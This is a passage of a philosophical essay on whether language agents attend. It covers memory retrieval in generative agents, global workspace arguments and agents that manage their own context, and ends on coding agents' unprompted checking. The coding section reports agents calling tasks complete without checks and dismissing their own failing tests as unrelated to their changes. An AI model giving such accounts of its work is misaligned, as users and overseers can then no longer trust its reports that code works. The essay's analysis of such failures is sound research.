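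The program then rescales each component so that the lowest value in the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It adds the three and puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit.

Only the importance score is a judgement by the language model, which makes it when the memory is stored, not when the character needs it. Recency is calculated from a timestamp. For relevance, Park and colleagues use a language model to produce the embeddings, but ordinary code compares them without prompting the model to judge whether the memory is relevant. Students in Stanford's *CS 222*, a course on AI agents, rebuild the system with three separate functions, one that uses the time of last access, one that looks up the stored importance rating, and one that calculates the cosine similarity.

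### A baker's three memories

Suppose a simulated character named Ines runs a bakery and has three memories. She wiped the counter an hour ago. Her flour supplier told her 24 hours ago that the next delivery would be late. Her sister announced 100 hours ago that she was moving abroad. The program hasn't retrieved any of these memories since. A customer now asks whether there will be bread on Saturday. In the table, arrows point from raw scores to rescaled ones. The last two columns show what would happen if Ines's mother came in instead and asked for news of the family.

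| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance (customer) | Total (customer) | Relevance (mother) | Total (mother) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping the counter | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Late flour delivery | 0.887 → 0.72 | 4 → 0.43 | 0.70 → 1.00 | 2.15 | 0.25 → 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Sister moving abroad | 0.606 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 → 1.00 | 2.00 |

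The memories are the same in both cases and only their relevance changes, so the late delivery comes first for the customer and the sister's move comes first for the mother.

Rescaling can let an irrelevant memory change how the others rank. Suppose Ines has a fourth memory, trivial and irrelevant, which the program last retrieved about six weeks ago. When the customer asks about bread, this memory scores 0 and comes last, but it stretches the recency scale, so 100 hours no longer counts as very old. The sister's move rises from 1.00 to 1.61 and overtakes wiping the counter, which stays at 1.20. Probably nobody planned this effect, and it serves no purpose of Ines's.

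The ranking changes with the situation, but Wu's intelligibility constraint requires it to fit what Ines is trying to do. Suppose she secretly plans to close the bakery. Wu likens an intention to a setting of weights, but Ines's weights are 1, 1 and 1 whatever she intends. Her plan is only a sentence in the list, ranked by the same formula as her memory of wiping the counter.

A character's aims can affect relevance if the query mentions them, but it often doesn't. When she notices something, the program searches her memories with two standard queries, one about her relationship to the thing or person and one about what that thing or person is doing. Her aims don't affect the importance rating, because the prompt for that rating contains the memory but no description of her. A late flour delivery could therefore get the same rating for a student as for a baker. The model receives a summary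 of her goals before it generates her reaction, but only after the formula has ranked her memories.

The periodic conclusions are an exception, because the model writes the questions that the program uses to search the list. For most of what a character does, though, her goals only indirectly influence which memories the model sees.

### Fifty places in a workspace

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini saw in this formula the beginnings of a global workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that if global workspace theory is true, a few simple changes to Park and colleagues' characters would make them conscious. They distil four conditions from the theory:

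1. The system has modules that work in parallel.
2. Representations from these modules compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace. Both the modules (bottom-up attention) and the state of the workspace (top-down attention) influence which ones get in.
3. The workspace maintains the representations and works on them, for instance by making them more coherent.
4. The workspace sends the results back to enough of the modules.

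Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the original characters probably fall short. Everything a character perceives enters the memory stream without passing through a bottleneck, and it isn't clear that the characters have parallel modules. They would therefore split the stream into a module for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans, all connected to a central workspace.

A "competition function" would decide what may enter the workspace, selecting 50 items at a time. Ten would be the perceptions that the perception module rates as most salient. The other 40 would be the beliefs, desires and plans with the highest scores for importance, relevance and recency, as in Park and colleagues' formula. A second function could then clear out old contents. In one version, it ranks the 50 new items together with those already in the workspace and keeps the top 50.

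They interpret importance and salience as bottom-up attention, because a module assigns them to its own contents. They interpret relevance as top-down attention, because it depends on the current situation.

This is a reasonable way to add a bottleneck, but it matches human attention only loosely. Perceptions never compete with beliefs, so in a quiet room, ten dull perceptions of furniture would get in while the belief ranked 41st stayed out. Relevance to the situation is also different from relevance to a goal. If Ines's customer started talking about football, her memories of football would become more relevant even if she was trying to find out how many loaves he wanted, which psychologists would count as a distraction in a person.

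The function also falls short of the second condition, which requires the state of the workspace to influence the competition. Its inputs are the contents of the three modules, not those of the workspace. Relevance would count as top-down in the required sense only if the workspace's contents helped define the "current situation". The version in which new items compete with old ones partly meets the condition, since what is already in the workspace then affects what can stay there.

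None of the four conditions requires a subject to do the selecting. That is not a fault in a theory of consciousness, but "attention" in the second condition therefore requires less than it does in Wu's or Jennings's sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an objection based on a network of five neurons, with two for sensing, two for the workspace and one for moving a limb, which might come close to meeting all four conditions. It would have something like bottom-up and top-down attention in their sense, yet it would seem no more capable of attending to anything than Wu's gumball sorter.

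They answer that consciousness may also require something like the capacity for agency, which tiny networks lack but language agents have. They set aside more demanding ideas of agency, saying that the science of consciousness gives little reason to adopt them. But a theory of attention may give such a reason. If attending is something a subject does, then whether the system attends depends partly on whether anything in it counts as a subject.

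### The reductio with a retrieval module

Wu's argument about the woman's glass was meant to show that a selection made by a part of her can be her own. Wu says that a similar argument works for mental actions that draw on memory, so one can try it on Ines. Let S be the whole character, including the model, the program and the list of memories. R is the retrieval module, and D is the memory of the late delivery.

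1. Suppose that R selects D and S does not. R's selecting neither constitutes S's selecting nor suffices for it.
2. R's selection does all the memory work that the answer to the customer requires.
3. Then S's own remembering of D does not guide the answer. R's record of D guides it.
4. But S does answer the customer on the basis of what she remembers.
5. Steps 3 and 4 conflict, so the supposition in step 1 is false. R's selecting must constitute S's selecting or suffice for it.

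If the argument works, Ines attends to the late delivery when she answers, even though a formula selected that memory by adding three numbers. The argument would also show that a subject's attention can depend on a few lines of code outside the neural network. Many other agents that run a search before they respond might then also attend.

Even so, this would usually be what Wu calls involuntary attention. Ines's intentions have so little influence on the ranking that her remembering the delivery would be more like a tune coming into her head than trying to recall what the supplier said.

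A critic could object to step 2 on the grounds that R may only supply the options, as the binding of visual features does on Wu's account. In the case of the glass, the visual subsystem determines exactly which measurements guide the hand. The retrieval module, however, usually puts several memories into the prompt, and the model's answer may draw on only one of them. When a character reacts to something, the model also summarises the retrieved memories before it decides what to do. The objection wouldn't apply if the context window had room for only one memory, but the simulation didn't work that way.

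Step 4 is a more serious problem, because it is doubtful whether anyone in Smallville remembers or answers anything. Park and colleagues write in a footnote that their descriptions of characters doing things are shorthand. They compare the characters to animated figures in Disney films and say that the characters' behaviour doesn't imply genuine agency. If that is right, the first three steps may just describe the software accurately, with nothing for them to conflict with.

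The woman with the glass is obviously acting, which gives us reason to reject the supposition in her case. In Ines's case, a critic can instead keep the supposition and conclude that she isn't acting.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would defend step 4. They have argued elsewhere that on many theories of belief and desire, language agents have both. On their view, a stored sentence counts as a belief because of its role in what the agent does. The sentence about the flour would then be one of Ines's beliefs, and when it shapes her answer, she answers on the basis of what she believes. This is a serious position, and a footnote that disclaims agency is not an argument against it. But a critic can describe the same sentence as a record that a program looks up and passes to a language model, which writes a line for a character. This description doesn't require anyone to believe the sentence.

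The reductio can't settle this dispute, because it assumes there is a subject who acts on what she remembers. If there is, the argument gives some reason to attribute the retrieval module's selections to her. If the subject were the language model alone, the retrieval module would not be part of her, and would be more like a secretary who fetches a file for a manager.

### Did the designers do the selecting?

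Even if Ines is a subject, one might still attribute the selection to Park and colleagues, because they wrote the formula.

Later researchers have criticised the formula on similar grounds, though their concern was performance rather than who attends. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Memorize*, object that experts set the weights by hand and the system doesn't learn them from experience. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) also describes the weights as fixed and hand-set.

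A designer can change what a character remembers by changing the formula, without changing what the character wants. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the formula for coding agents, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. With those weights, when the customer asks about bread, the sister's move would score 2.00 and wiping the counter 1.10, which reverses their original order. In an exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models*, students compare the standard formula with one that adds a fourth component for emotion and gives unpleasant memories extra weight, while everything else about the characters stays the same.

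The designers have a lot of influence, but writing a rule is different from making a particular selection under it. Suppose a football coach decides that the tallest player present always goes in goal. One day, while the coach is away, a new player turns up who is taller than the rest. She goes in goal under the rule, although the coach has never heard of her. The coach is responsible for the rule but didn't pick her. Similarly, Park and colleagues didn't select the memory of the late delivery over that of the sister's move, because they knew nothing about either. They would have selected it if they had written code that put that particular memory into every prompt.

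The distinction isn't always sharp. A student who gives unpleasant memories extra weight knows that they will come up more often, but not which ones. The researchers also made a specific choice about Isabella when they gave her the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, but they didn't choose in which later conversations it would come up.

This answers the claim that the designers made each selection, but it doesn't show that Ines made any of them. The new player didn't put herself in goal either. Whoever cut the holes in Wu's gumball sorter didn't sort today's gumballs, but that doesn't mean the sorter pays attention to them. Perhaps no subject selected the late delivery.

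### The comparison with evolution

People didn't write the rules of their own attention either. Evolution presumably has much to do with why a slamming door draws a reader's attention, but the reader is still the one who attends to it. If people can attend under rules they didn't write, the origin of Ines's formula doesn't by itself rule out her attending.

Human memory offers a closer parallel. *Learning What to Remember* cites the rational analysis of memory, a theory that people forget information at about the rate it stops being likely to be useful. If the theory is right, people's memories follow something like a recency rule that people didn't choose. We still say that the person remembers or forgets.

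Unlike evolution, designers have purposes. Park and colleagues wanted characters whose behaviour looked believable, and they tested this by having 100 people rank the characters' answers in interviews. A formula that is good for this purpose need not be good for the character. A shopkeeper who remembered every conversation word for word might serve her customers better but seem less like a real person. So one could say the formula serves the designers' goals and not Ines's.

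That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle who attends. Suppose parents train a child to notice spelling mistakes because they want to impress the neighbours. The habit began with the parents' goal, but it is the child who notices the mistakes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that consciousness doesn't require training by imagining a machine that instantly assembles an exact duplicate of you from inanimate material. The duplicate's brain has never evolved or learned anything, but they think it would be conscious. The example also bears on attention. The duplicate would presumably reach for a glass as you do, and it seems natural to say that it would attend to the glass. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think a state is about something only if it has the right history. On their view, the duplicate would at first have no memories or intentions. But if the duplicate would attend,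 the origin of a selection rule matters less than how the rule works now.

Ines and a person differ most in how the rule works now. People's attention evolved, but their goals can redirect it and their experience can change it. Someone waiting for a phone call notices sounds she would otherwise ignore. Ines can't change her weights, and a new goal doesn't change them either. This is a better objection than that somebody else wrote the formula, because it would still apply if the weights had evolved, and it would lose much of its force if the designers had made them depend on what Ines wanted.

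Some later systems move in that direction. Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed weights with a small network that sets the weights for each combination of situation and memory. It learns from earlier successful attempts at a task. Hong and He (2025), in *Enhancing memory retrieval in generative agents through LLM-trained cross attention networks*, go further and replace the whole formula. Their network compares a query for the character's current state with a key for each memory, much as an attention head does with tokens. They train it using a language model's judgments of whether the memories the network retrieves suit the character's state better than those from an older method.

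Training doesn't by itself make the selection the character's own, since engineers still decide what the training rewards. But a network that takes a description of the character's state as input can respond to her goals if the description includes them. To test this, one could give Ines the same memories and the same customer, change only whether she wants to keep the bakery open, and check whether the ranking changes. The original formula would produce the same ranking unless someone had written her goal into the query.

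## Agents that choose what enters their own context

In many agents newer than Ines, the language model writes the search query itself after reading the user's request. It may also choose which text to keep, condense or delete. This removes one reason to deny that such an agent attends, because the selection changes with the task. But a person who fetches a folder from a filing cabinet hasn't yet attended to anything inside it, and the same may be true of a model that requests a document.

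*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) describes an early system of this kind. Its design borrows from operating systems, which make a computer seem to have more memory than it does by moving data to and from the disk. The model can call functions to search a store of past messages or to save facts in notes that stay in its context window. When the window is about 70 per cent full, the scaffold inserts a warning so that the model can save what it needs. When the window is full, the scaffold replaces the oldest messages with a summary. The model can still find the removed messages in the store.

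Packer and colleagues tested the system with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent correctly when it had only a summary, and 92.5 per cent when it could search the conversations through MemGPT. The improvement reflects having the full text as much as letting the model search it, since a summary leaves out many of the details such questions ask about.

### Learning to search

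In MemGPT, written instructions explained the functions to the model. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the steps that led to rewards more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small models this way to answer factual questions using a search program.

The model reasons about the question in writing. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers, and the scaffold passes the query to the search program, which returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model can then search again or answer, up to a maximum number of turns. So the model determines whether to search, what to search for and usually when to stop, but a fixed program picks the passages. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the scaffold adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink" to the transcript,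 so text that looks like the model's second thoughts may have been written by a programmer.

Jin and colleagues rewarded a model only for answers that exactly matched the reference answer, not for searching, yet it searched more often as training went on. On seven sets of questions, their best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 per cent, compared with 30.4 per cent for a standard method that searches once, using the question as the query. But the standard method used a model without this training. Even without searching, a trained model scored 27.6 per cent and an untrained one 18.1 per cent, so better queries probably account for only part of the gain.

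### Learning to delete and condense

A model that searches keeps adding text to its context window. *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to remove text as well. Each record of an action and its result has an identifying number. At any point, the model can list records to delete and write a note to replace them. The scaffold then deletes those records and keeps the note, which the model can later delete too.

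Leading models of the time were bad at editing their own context. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored the editing tool, called it repeatedly, or lost track of the task after using it. To get usable training examples, Zhang, Shu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 on tasks and added a reminder to consider editing the context once it passed 8,000 tokens, then a stronger one past 16,000. They kept the runs that ended in a correct answer, deleted the reminders, and trained smaller models to imitate those runs. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.1 for exceeding 20,000 tokens or 40 steps.

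The test tasks each combined two to eight separate questions. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, answered 59.1 per cent of the questions correctly. A method that kept only the most recent 8,000 tokens and a summary of the rest scored 50.1 per cent, but it did not have the training. A version of the trained model that had to edit its context every five turns is a closer comparison, and it scored 58.2 per cent. Letting the model choose when to edit therefore added less than one percentage point on average. The gain was larger on tasks with eight questions (54.3 against 51.6 per cent), but the fixed schedule did slightly better on tasks with two.

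The models' learned deletion patterns are better evidence about the source of the selection. The larger model usually removed about two records at a time while working on a question and about six after finishing one. The smaller model removed about six each time. Nobody had written either pattern into the reward, and the larger model's pattern followed the progress of its task.

In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a model divide its work into branches. The model opens a branch by writing instructions for a subtask, such as checking when an album came out, then does the subtask and closes the branch with a message about the outcome. The scaffold removes every step inside the branch from the model's context and leaves only the message. The model decides where each branch starts and ends and writes the message that replaces it, but the removal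 is automatic. The scaffold also limits the number of branches to ten in the main tests and doesn't let the model open one branch inside another.

Sun and colleagues added penalties to the usual reward for a correct result. When the main thread passed half its maximum length, they penalised everything the model wrote there except the steps that opened branches. They applied a smaller penalty when another model, GPT-5-nano, judged that a branch had strayed from its subtask. They also penalised failed tool calls.

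Sun and colleagues compared their branching agent with one that summarised its context whenever the window filled up. Both used the same base model and were trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions with a fixed collection of documents, the branching agent scored 62.0 per cent and the summarising agent 52.7. On a test of repairing real software, the scores were 58.0 and 55.0. Without the penalties in training, the branching agent scored 56.7 per cent on the research questions. So about four points of its nine-point lead there came from branching itself, and the rest from the penalties.

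The penalties also had a large effect on how the agent managed its context. With the ordinary reward alone, the main thread on the research questions grew from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300. With the penalties, it shrank to 7,800. The agent therefore learned to keep its context short from the penalties Sun and colleagues set, not from trying to answer correctly. The habit can still be the agent's own, like the trained child's eye for spelling mistakes. But a selection can evidently suit the current task while the agent's general way of selecting serves the designers' wish for short contexts.

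### Reading by writing code

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, give the model even more freedom. They store a long input as a variable in a programming environment and at first show the model only basic facts about it, such as its length, its opening words and how to access the rest. The model then writes code to inspect the input. For example, it might find every line that contains a certain name, print a few of them, and send each of the surrounding pages to another model call with a question.

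The scaffold runs the code and shortens long printouts before adding them to the model's context. Otherwise, the model determines which parts of the input to read, in what order, and which to leave to other calls. Most of the experiments gave existing models instructions but no extra training. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also trained a small model on 1,000 examples of this method, and its scores rose by a median of 28 per cent across four tests.

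They gave GPT-5 questions from BrowseComp-Plus along with 1,000 documents, which came to 6 to 11 million tokens, when the model could take in only 272,000 at once. With their method it answered 91.3 per cent correctly, compared with 70.5 per cent for an agent that read through the documents and summarised them whenever its context window filled. The summarising agent may have scored lower partly because a much smaller model wrote its summaries, to save money. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 per cent when the researchers put the documents in a file for it. OpenCode also lets the model choose what to read, so both results favour choosing over routine summarising.

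On a test that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, the new method scored 58.0 out of 100, OpenCode with a file scored 4.8, and the summarising agent scored 0.1. The new method's code could loop through the entries and start a separate model call for each piece. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such calls as a stack of frames, in which the model's context holds only the active frame and each subproblem returns only its answer. The main call can therefore give a correct answer about text that was never in its context.

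### What commercial agents do now

Commercial agents combine the model's choices with fixed rules. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, change and delete files that last from one conversation to the next. Claude requests each operation, and the developer's application carries it out. Claude chooses which file to open, but when a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's system adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else, along with a warning that the context might be reset at any moment.

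Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a different feature, which gives the model no choice. By default, once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, the system removes all but the latest three tool results before the prompt reaches Claude. It leaves a placeholder for each result it removes. Developers can change the numbers or protect the results of certain tools. If Claude also has the memory tool, it gets a warning first so it can save what matters. MemGPT worked similarly in 2023.

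In automatic summarising, or compaction, the number of tokens usually determines when the summary is made, but Claude writes it. Under the default instructions in one version, the summary should cover the user's request, the current state of the work, important discoveries, next steps and anything else worth preserving, such as the user's preferences. In Claude Code, the user can ask for a summary that focuses on a particular bug. A fixed rule still determines which recent files the program reloads afterwards, and according to Anthropic, the program restores only the location of a file longer than 5,000 tokens.

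OpenAI also offers compaction that starts when a conversation passes a set number of tokens. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained specifically to work across several context windows in this way. A model trained this way can learn what it will need later, even if it doesn't choose when to write it down.

The fixed rules are often effective. In an internal test of complex search tasks, Anthropic found that clearing old results by rule improved performance by 29 per cent, and that adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39 per cent. Control also isn't always moving towards the model that does the task. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) adds a second agent, which reviews recent work at fixed intervals and decides whether to remind the first agent of something. The first agent doesn't ask for these reminders, so in this respect it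 is like Ines.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the manager of a letting agency asks an AI agent whether the tenant in flat 12 may keep a dog. The agent has a memory directory, a search program for the agency's documents, and a scaffold that removes old results when the context gets too long.

| Step | What happens | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt contains the manager's question, the agency's instructions and an order to check the memory directory | The manager, the agency's engineers and the AI company |
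| 2 | The model sees two file names, opens "lease notes" and leaves "contractor rates" closed | The model |
| 3 | The notes don't mention pets, so the model searches for "flat 12 lease pets" | The model |
| 4 | The search returns the lease's clause on pets, a complaint about a cat in flat 21, and an old advertisement for flat 12 | The search program |
| 5 | The clause allows pets with the landlord's written consent, so the model searches for "written consent dog flat 12" | The model |
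| 6 | The search returns a letter of consent and two unrelated letters | The search program |
| 7 | The model runs more searches to check that the landlord hasn't withdrawn consent, and the context gets close to its limit. After a warning, the model saves a note that the lease requires written consent and that a letter dated 3 May gives it | A fixed threshold sets the time; the model picks the content |
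| 8 | The scaffold removes the oldest results, including the clause | A fixed rule |
| 9 | The model answers that the tenant may keep the dog, and mentions the letter | The model |

If the manager had asked about subletting instead, the model would have used different search terms and saved a different note. The search program would have returned other passages, but only because the search terms were different. The rule in step 8 would still have removed whatever was oldest.

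So the model passes a test that Ines's formula failed, because it selects what guides its next step, and its selections change when the goal changes, without anyone rewriting the code. This meets Wu's intelligibility constraint, provided the manager's question gives the agent an intention of its own, as Cherry's instructions did for his participants.

### Attending or opening a filing cabinet?

Wu also requires the input to an action to be a state of the subject, such as a perception or a memory. Before step 6, nothing in the model represents the letter of 3 May. The model represents the kind of letter it is looking for, but has no information about whether one exists. The letter therefore can't guide the query, and the clause guides it instead, because the clause is already in the context window and mentions written consent.

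If the agent attends to anything when it writes the second query, it attends to the clause and the manager's question, and that attention guides its request for the letter. As in the argument about the glass, fetching a document enables attention to it but doesn't constitute it. Similarly, if the manager walked to a filing cabinet and opened the drawer for flat 12, she would be attending to the labels on the drawers, and only later to the letter.

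Eye movements complicate this. When people move their eyes, they also arrange their inputs, because they bring a new part of the scene to the centre of vision, where they see most detail. Yet vision scientists treat these movements as shifts of attention. Unlike in the filing cabinet case, people can usually see the target dimly before they look straight at it, so perceiving it can guide their eyes towards it.

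An agent sometimes has something similar. In step 2, the model can see the name "lease notes" before it opens the file, and a recursive language model sees the opening words of its input. Each gives the model a little information about the file or input itself, so there is some reason to say that the model attends first to part of it and then to the rest. Searching for a letter that may not exist is more like turning round to see whether anyone is behind you.

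The comparison with recall is more favourable to the agent. Suppose the manager tries to remember whether the landlord ever agreed to a dog. She keeps the question in mind and waits for an answer. She can't inspect the memory before it comes to her, and she doesn't control how her brain matches the question to it. Still, Wu would say she attends to the memory once it guides her thinking. The agent's search is similar, because the model supplies the cue and another process finds the match.

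However, the memory was hers before she recalled it, whereas the letter was in the agency's files. If those files are outside the agent, searching them is looking something up. Notes that the agent wrote itself are better candidates for its own memories, though this depends on whether an external store can be part of a mind. Even if it can, retrieving a note would be like trying to remember, and the agent would attend to the note only once the note guided something.

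Deleting and condensing text avoid this problem, because the text is already in the context window. To delete one record and keep the next, the model has to respond to the two differently. On Wu's account, an agent attends to a record in deleting it. Afterwards the agent isn't ignoring the record, because ignoring something requires being able to attend to it. Someone who has left a party, for example, isn't ignoring the conversations there. Removing a distraction can therefore spare an agent from having to select, but it isn't selective attention to what remains.

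Deleting a record may not remove all of its influence, just as a juror told to disregard a remark may already have formed an opinion because of it. Zhang, Shu and colleagues point out that the model's vectors for later tokens already contain information from the deleted ones. They split their training runs at each deletion so that the model would learn from the context as it stood after the deletion.

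Writing the note in step 7 is the best case for attention in the task. The model has many passages available and could write many different notes. It uses the clause and the letter because they bear on the dog, and leaves out the cat in flat 21. This matches each part of Wu's account, since one of several inputs guides one of several possible responses in line with a goal. The note then affects later steps. *FoldAct* (2025) identifies this as a difficulty for training, because an agent that writes its own summaries changes what it will later observe, and standard methods don't allow for that.

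Code is a less promising case. Suppose a recursive language model writes a line of code that keeps every sentence containing "consent" and discards a million others. The code sorts sentences as the gumball machine sorts gumballs, without attending to any of them. The model is more like an owner who cuts new holes in the machine for each job. This answers part of the complaint about Ines, whose rule came from outside and never changed. But cutting the holes doesn't amount to attending to each gumball, and the model attends at most to the sentences the code prints.

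### One level down

Every selection the model makes in the table depends on earlier selections inside the network. Before the model could search for "written consent", something had to give the clause more influence than the advertisement. Attention heads must have carried information from the clause, and the idea of consent may have entered the J-space. So the question of who selects also applies to these internal processes.

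A critic could conclude that an agent's choice of context adds nothing to the case that it attends. If the internal selection is already the agent's attending, the search query only expresses it. If it isn't, the query is just the output of a mechanism, and sending it to a search program doesn't make that mechanism a subject.

The critic is right that a query can't be what makes the internal selection count as attention. This doesn't lead to the kind of endless regress Henry raised, because the network doesn't write another query to decide which query to write. Similarly, people's eye movements depend on earlier selection in the brain. They still look at things, but their eye movements can't be the whole explanation of attention.

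An agent's choice of context is also better evidence about the whole system than a single internal selection. An attention head's weights apply to one token, and their effect may disappear in the next layer. In the letting agency example, the clause affects a search, then a note, and then the answer, even after the scaffold has removed the clause itself. This resembles the wolf's steady attention to its prey in Wu's example. If the same goal guides all these steps, it is more natural to attribute the selection to the agent than to one of its parts.

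But the same behaviour could come from separate habits. Training might have taught the model to put nouns from the user's question into a query, and to copy dates and conditions into a note, without a shared goal controlling both. The experiments on the J-space suggest a test. Researchers could leave the manager's question unchanged but replace the dog with subletting in the model's internal representation of the task before the first search. If this one change redirected the later queries, the note and the answer, that would be good evidence that a common goal controls all the selections. If the queries changed but the note still concerned the dog, the steps would look more like separate habits.

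## A coding agent that checks its work only when told to

The letting agency's assistant looked through the files because the manager had asked it a question. People also notice things nobody asked about. For example, a plumber who comes to fix a tap will react to a smell of gas.

Dan Hicks, of the philosophy department at the University of California, Merced, suspects that Claude Code lacks something like this. *LLMs lack latent attention?* (Hicks, 2026) describes three weeks of using it on small projects such as a chatroom app. Claude was very good at spotting errors, predicting bugs before running the code, and writing tests when explicitly told to. Otherwise, it would write faulty code and declare the task complete without checking anything, even when its own plan ended with a list of checks.

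Hicks explains this with an idea from a talk by Jelle Bruineberg, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Copenhagen. People have many goals and interests, most of which don't matter at any given moment, but a slight change in the situation can make one of them matter a lot. Something must therefore monitor the interests that don't currently matter and activate them when they become relevant. Bruineberg calls this latent attention. The idea fits well with Jennings's view that the subject is made up of interests.

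By Wu's standard, an interest held in reserve isn't yet attention, since it guides no response until the smell reaches the plumber. But it can influence what someone attends to automatically. In Wu's example, when people search an X-ray for signs of disease, those with no medical training look at whatever is conspicuous, while trained readers look at what matters medically. In these terms, Hicks's question is whether training has given Claude a similar readiness to look for errors without being reminded.

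The observation is an anecdote from one user, who kept no count and doesn't say which version of Claude was involved. The detail about the plan also fits the diagnosis badly. If the checks were already written in the context window, the interest in working code wasn't latent. Claude had stated an intention and then failed to carry it out, which psychologists would call a failure of prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something one planned to do later.

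### What agents check

Larger studies suggest that current agents nearly always run some tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding models series of 20 requests in real software projects and ran hidden tests after each request. They also examined the commands behind 300 submissions that failed the hidden tests and 300 that passed, drawn from five models. The agents had run their own tests before 99.7 per cent of the failed submissions and 98.7 per cent of the successful ones.

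This counts against Hicks's observation, but it isn't a clean test of unprompted checking. The only Claude model in the sample came out two months after Hicks wrote, and the agents were told that each submission would be verified.

The scaffold may contain an instruction to test the work even when the user gives none. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) reports that recorded sessions of Codex contained an instruction to "proactively run tests" and do whatever else was needed to make sure the task was complete. Checking that looks spontaneous to the user may therefore follow an engineer's instruction. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that the experienced developers Willison, Hashimoto and Steinberger also describe telling their agents to test or verify the work at the end.

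The agents' own tests are a poor guide to whether the code works. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, each of which built a feature and then extended it over several stages in one continuous session. The agent's own tests were passing at the end of about 74 per cent of stages, but only 53 per cent of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50 per cent of all stages. When an earlier stage had gone wrong, the agent failed to notice during the next stage in 95 per cent of cases. When an agent's own tests failed at the end of a stage, it dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes or older than them in 321 of 367 cases. It had run the same test on the old code to find out in only 23 of those 321.

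These results illustrate latent attention better than the chatroom app does. An interest in whether last week's code works can stay in the background until new code depends on it, and the agents rarely brought it forward. But a simpler explanation is that they couldn't recognise the errors. Cuadron and Gupta had models review finished code and judge whether it was correct. The models were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The errors were hard to find, since each had already got past the agent that made it. Still, if an agent can't find an error when it is looking for one, its failure to find the same error unprompted is weak evidence about latent attention.

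In one of the cases that Cuadron and Gupta traced, GPT-5.6 did check for possible damage without being told to. It had to make three functions work in combination, and before changing them it searched the project's history for older behaviour that the change might break. It saw that the functions dated from the previous change and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. It had written them itself one request earlier, in a conversation it could no longer see, and its new version broke them. So an interest in not breaking things became active without a prompt, but the agent then judged badly.

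### Speaking up without being asked

Outside programming, researchers have come closer to measuring what Hicks describes. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains conversations in which a user mentions something early on, such as putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, and after some unrelated talk says "I've arrived." A good assistant would then mention the cello. In some versions, the user makes a distracting request at the same time. In others, the danger has already passed, so the assistant should not bring it up.

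The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The last column is for conversations stretched to about 40,000 tokens.

| Situation | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger remains | 62.9 | 98.2 | 92.6 |
| Danger remains, with a distracting request | 22.3 | 91.6 | 78.3 |
| Danger has passed | 82.7 | 43.9 | 39.8 |

GPT-5.2, itself no longer recent, hardly ever missed the cello, but the third row shows that it also gave a warning in more than half the cases where none was needed. Its success in the first two rows therefore came partly from a habit of issuing reminders, whereas latent attention is supposed to be selective.

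Zhang and colleagues also asked the models directly about the same facts, such as where the cello was. Leading models answered about 98 per cent of these questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but their unprompted warnings became less reliable as the conversation grew. So the models often still had access to the information when they failed to act on it. We can't say that with any confidence about the coding errors.

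Agents do much worse when they have to look for the relevant change. In *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), agents went through a simulated week of daily activities in which they also had to act at the right moment, such as booking an appointment when a slot appeared online. They could see some of the cues only by checking places such as their email. The best setup let agents switch on periodic reminders to check, and scored 65.1 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken actions. On tasks with cues hidden somewhere other than the clock, the best result was 15.8 per cent, from a setup that reminded the agent every half-hour but also produced many mistaken actions.

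Models can neglect explicit standing instructions too. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models followed formatting instructions 2 to 21 per cent less often when they also had a problem to solve. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end the answer, and hardly at all for instructions to avoid something. Hicks's plan, with its checks at the end, may have failed in a similar way, although it was for a long task and the study tested single answers.

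Engineers can add the missing monitoring as a separate component. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory system that records future objectives, detects cues, and decides separately whether to act on each cue. The system outperformed existing memory systems on delayed intentions while limiting unnecessary interventions.

### Goal, pointer or material

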